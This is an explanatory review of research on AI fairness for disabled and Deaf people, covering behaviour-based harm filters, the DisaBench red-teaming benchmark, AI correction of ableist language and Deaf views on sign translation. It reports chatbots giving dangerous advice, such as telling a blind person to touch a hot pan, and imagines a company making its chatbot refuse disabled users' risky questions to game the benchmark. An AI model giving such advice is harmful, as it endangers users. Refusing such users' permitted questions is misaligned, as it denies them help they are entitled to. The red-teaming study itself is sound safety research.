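Sabadin and colleagues propose defining harm by behaviour, such as threatening people, cutting them off from their friends, or pressing them for money. They imagine a 13-year-old receiving the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". It may be part of an attempt at sexual abuse if an unknown adult sent it, but an older brother may just be planning a surprise present. A filter that checks only the words must treat both cases alike. People make threats and demand secrecy in every language, so they expect behaviour to be a more stable target than vocabulary.

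They state this expectation as two hypotheses. The first is that a system that recognises what messages do will separate harmful messages from harmless look-alikes about as well as a native speaker, in every language it serves. The second is that, among systems that separate them well, those that recognise what messages do will vary less across languages than those that rely on wording.

Both hypotheses are untested. Nobody has yet made the necessary test sets for grooming, coercion or scams. The five existing systems performed poorly, which leaves room for improvement but doesn't show that a system based on behaviour would do better. Sabadin runs Tuteliq, which develops such systems. Harding co-founded the company and Kingston advises it, so all three have an interest in the answer.

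The proposal could also reduce one harm by increasing another. To distinguish the brother from the stranger, a filter needs the rest of the conversation and data on who is writing to whom. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that this exposes more private speech to analysis. People the authorities already watch closely have the most to fear from that, and someone concerned with structural injustice would ask who else could access the analysis. Annotators would still have to decide what counts as harmful behaviour. When an aunt tells her niece to stop seeing a boyfriend, one annotator may see an attempt to isolate the girl and another may see ordinary family advice.

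One of their recommendations doesn't depend on the hypotheses. Developers who reduce a filter's false alarms for a community should not consider the work finished until they measure how well the filter still protects that community. The harms-based approach is enough to justify this if developers count both false alarms and missed harmful content.

Platforms can also make moderation errors less harmful. Black activists have reported that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, mention this example and discuss alternatives to deletion, including "quarantining", in which the recipient gets a warning and decides whether to open the message. A wrong warning about a post in AAE would still insult its writer, but other people could read the post.

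### Harms that filters don't recognise

Kim, Tanase and Mallon, three researchers at Microsoft, describe a chatbot that suggested a blind person touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. A filter for abusive language would not flag that reply. In *DisaBench* (2026), they set out to find such harms with the help of the people affected.

Researchers held five online workshops with more than 100 disabled people, recruited through a network for disabled employees. Participants described failures they had noticed when using AI. Specialists in red teaming, who deliberately try to make models fail, looked for more. In five further sessions, the researchers turned these failures into 12 categories of harm, including dangerous advice, pity, encouraging people to hide a disability, and "digital strain", which is output so long or badly organised that some people struggle to process it.

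Disabled contributors could veto any category they didn't find meaningful, but they couldn't insist on adding one, because the team kept only categories it could also observe in models' responses. This still gave them more power than most consultations do. But the contributors came from an employee network, so they presumably had jobs and may have had less to say about, for example, using a chatbot to claim disability benefits.

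Kim and colleagues wrote 175 prompts and gave them to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. They meant 94 of the prompts to provoke a harmful answer, and the other 81 were ordinary questions. Two annotators judged each of the 525 responses, and a third person settled their disagreements. The team classed 23.6% of the responses as harmful. The rate was 32.0% for Llama, 22.9% for Grok and 16.0% for Phi. Even the ordinary questions led to harmful answers 13.9% of the time. Prompts about sight loss had a harm rate of 37.3%, about twice the rate for neurodiversity and learning disabilities.

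Two standard filters caught only 1% and 2% of the harmful responses, so a company that relied on them would have concluded that the models were safe for disabled people. The benchmark would change which harms developers test for and whom they hire as annotators. The categories come from the harms-based approach, while the veto reflects the idea that communities should have authority over what counts as harming them.

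The annotations are weaker evidence than the workshops. There were only four main annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper. The team had no direct experience of being Deaf. The annotators' agreement on pity was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The person who settled disagreements knew about red teaming but had no lived experience of disability, and noticed fewer of the subtle harms. Kim and colleagues argue that lived experience is essential for this work, yet they gave someone without it the final say on more than a quarter of the responses. The benchmark is only in English, and they don't report whether any company has changed a model because of it.

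A company might most easily improve its results by having its chatbot refuse risky questions from disabled people. If a blind user asked how to cook an egg, a refusal would prevent burns but leave that user with less help than a sighted user gets. Under a capabilities approach, a good answer would enable the person to cook the egg, so it would explain how blind cooks do it. *DisaBench* offers some protection against such refusals, because one of its categories covers worse service for people who mention a disability.

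### Correcting other people's words

Designers could also use language models to help writers avoid ableist language, which treats disabled people as inferior or pitiable. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had GPT-4o write short stories about people with seven kinds of disability. They asked 110 disabled people to read a story about someone with a disability similar to their own, pick out ableist phrases, explain the problem and suggest new wording. In one story, a blind woman makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". Some readers objected that this was excessive praise for an everyday task.

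The researchers combined the responses into one set of comments for each story and had GPT-4o write another. More than 100 other disabled people compared the two sets, believing that AI had written both. They agreed with each set 72.3% of the time. When asked which they preferred, 43.9% chose GPT-4o's comments, 23.4% chose the human ones, and the rest had no preference. Participants found GPT-4o's comments clearer and more consistent, but they valued the human comments for their emotional depth and grounding in experience.

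This is a poor reason to replace disabled advisers with a model. The "human" comments were composites that GPT-4o had summarised and the researchers had then edited, so some of the awkwardness that readers disliked may have come from combining many people's answers. The contributors had also followed instructions to keep their explanations short, objective and free of personal stories. GPT-4o was correcting stories it had written itself. Participants in both groups had degrees and some experience of diversity or disability training.

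Some participants disliked the corrections or doubted the whole project. One felt removing a character's Deafness had made the story less nuanced. Another wrote, "Stop trying to force people to use one set of 'acceptable' language." A participant with experience of mental illness thought softening descriptions of it hid what people go through. A tool that corrected every phrase anyone had objected to could therefore remove disabled people's own accounts of their lives along with insults.

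Smith and colleagues recommend that such tools offer several possible wordings, preserve the writer's voice and state that readers disagree about what is ableist, which would replace automatic correction with optional suggestions. Concern about representational harm is a reason to build the tool, but the reason for making its suggestions optional is closer to the capability approach, since disabled writers need to be able to describe themselves as they choose. An employer could still require writers to accept the suggestions. Nobody in the study used a finished tool at work, so the study can't show how often writers would accept the suggestions or whether disabled readers would notice a difference.

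### Signed languages

Automatic translation between signed and spoken languages isn't yet good enough for everyday use. For *Nothing about us without us*, Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025) used an online questionnaire in ten written languages to find out what Deaf people want from it. They sent it to more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries and advertised it in 39 Facebook groups. In about a year, they received 42 responses, from 21 Deaf, 12 hard-of-hearing and nine hearing people.

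Respondents could choose any number of concerns from a list. The two most common, with 28 votes each, were that hearing people would make money from the technology and that few deaf people were leading or contributing to the work. Among Deaf respondents, 81% chose the first, 71% the second and 52% poor performance. Only a third of hearing respondents chose the first.

When asked whether anyone should develop sign language technology, 62% of Deaf respondents and 89% of hearing respondents said yes. Only one Deaf respondent said no, and the remaining third chose "other". A third of hard-of-hearing respondents also chose "other", and many of the comments from both groups set conditions. One respondent would probably support projects led by deaf people but not projects that left them out.

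Respondents' comments help explain why better accuracy wouldn't be enough. One had a friend with cancer who was expected to watch an interpreter on a hospital screen while in extreme pain. Video interpreting normally uses a human interpreter, so the problem was the hospital's choice of a screen, not the quality of machine translation. Another respondent feared that hearing people would make less effort because "there's an app for that". More accurate software could make this worse, since managers would find it easier to justify doing without interpreters.

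Others objected to how hearing researchers run the field. A deaf researcher described slowly being pushed out of it, and another respondent complained that hearing developers receive millions for systems that bring Deaf signers no benefit. Many Deaf people had earlier rejected gloves that hearing researchers designed to translate signs, partly because they felt the gloves reflected an attitude that hearing people are superior. The signer has to wear the gloves, while the hearing person doesn't have to learn anything.

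Abandoning the technology would also have drawbacks. Nine respondents mentioned shortages of interpreters or other limits on access, and one said high fees had kept them and their hearing children from getting services. More than 80% of Deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents thought the technology could make services more widely available. One said automatic captions had changed their life and expected machine signing to do something similar.

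These answers support building the technology if certain conditions are met. Community authority is a reason for Deaf people to lead projects and decide which ones to stop. Someone concerned with injustice would add that they should share in the money and the research jobs. The capability approach implies that hospitals should provide an in-person interpreter for any patient who can't follow one on a screen, and use software only when the patient would otherwise have no interpreter. Atwell and colleagues asked about the technology in general and didn't study any product in use, so they couldn't test whether conditions like these would work.

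The sample is too small to represent Deaf people worldwide, and all four researchers are hearing. They offered to try to arrange interpretation on request, but the questionnaire was in writing. Deaf people who had little access to written language at school would have found it hardest to answer, yet they might gain the most from services in sign. A company deciding whether to build such a service should ask them about it in their own sign languages, preferably through Deaf interviewers.
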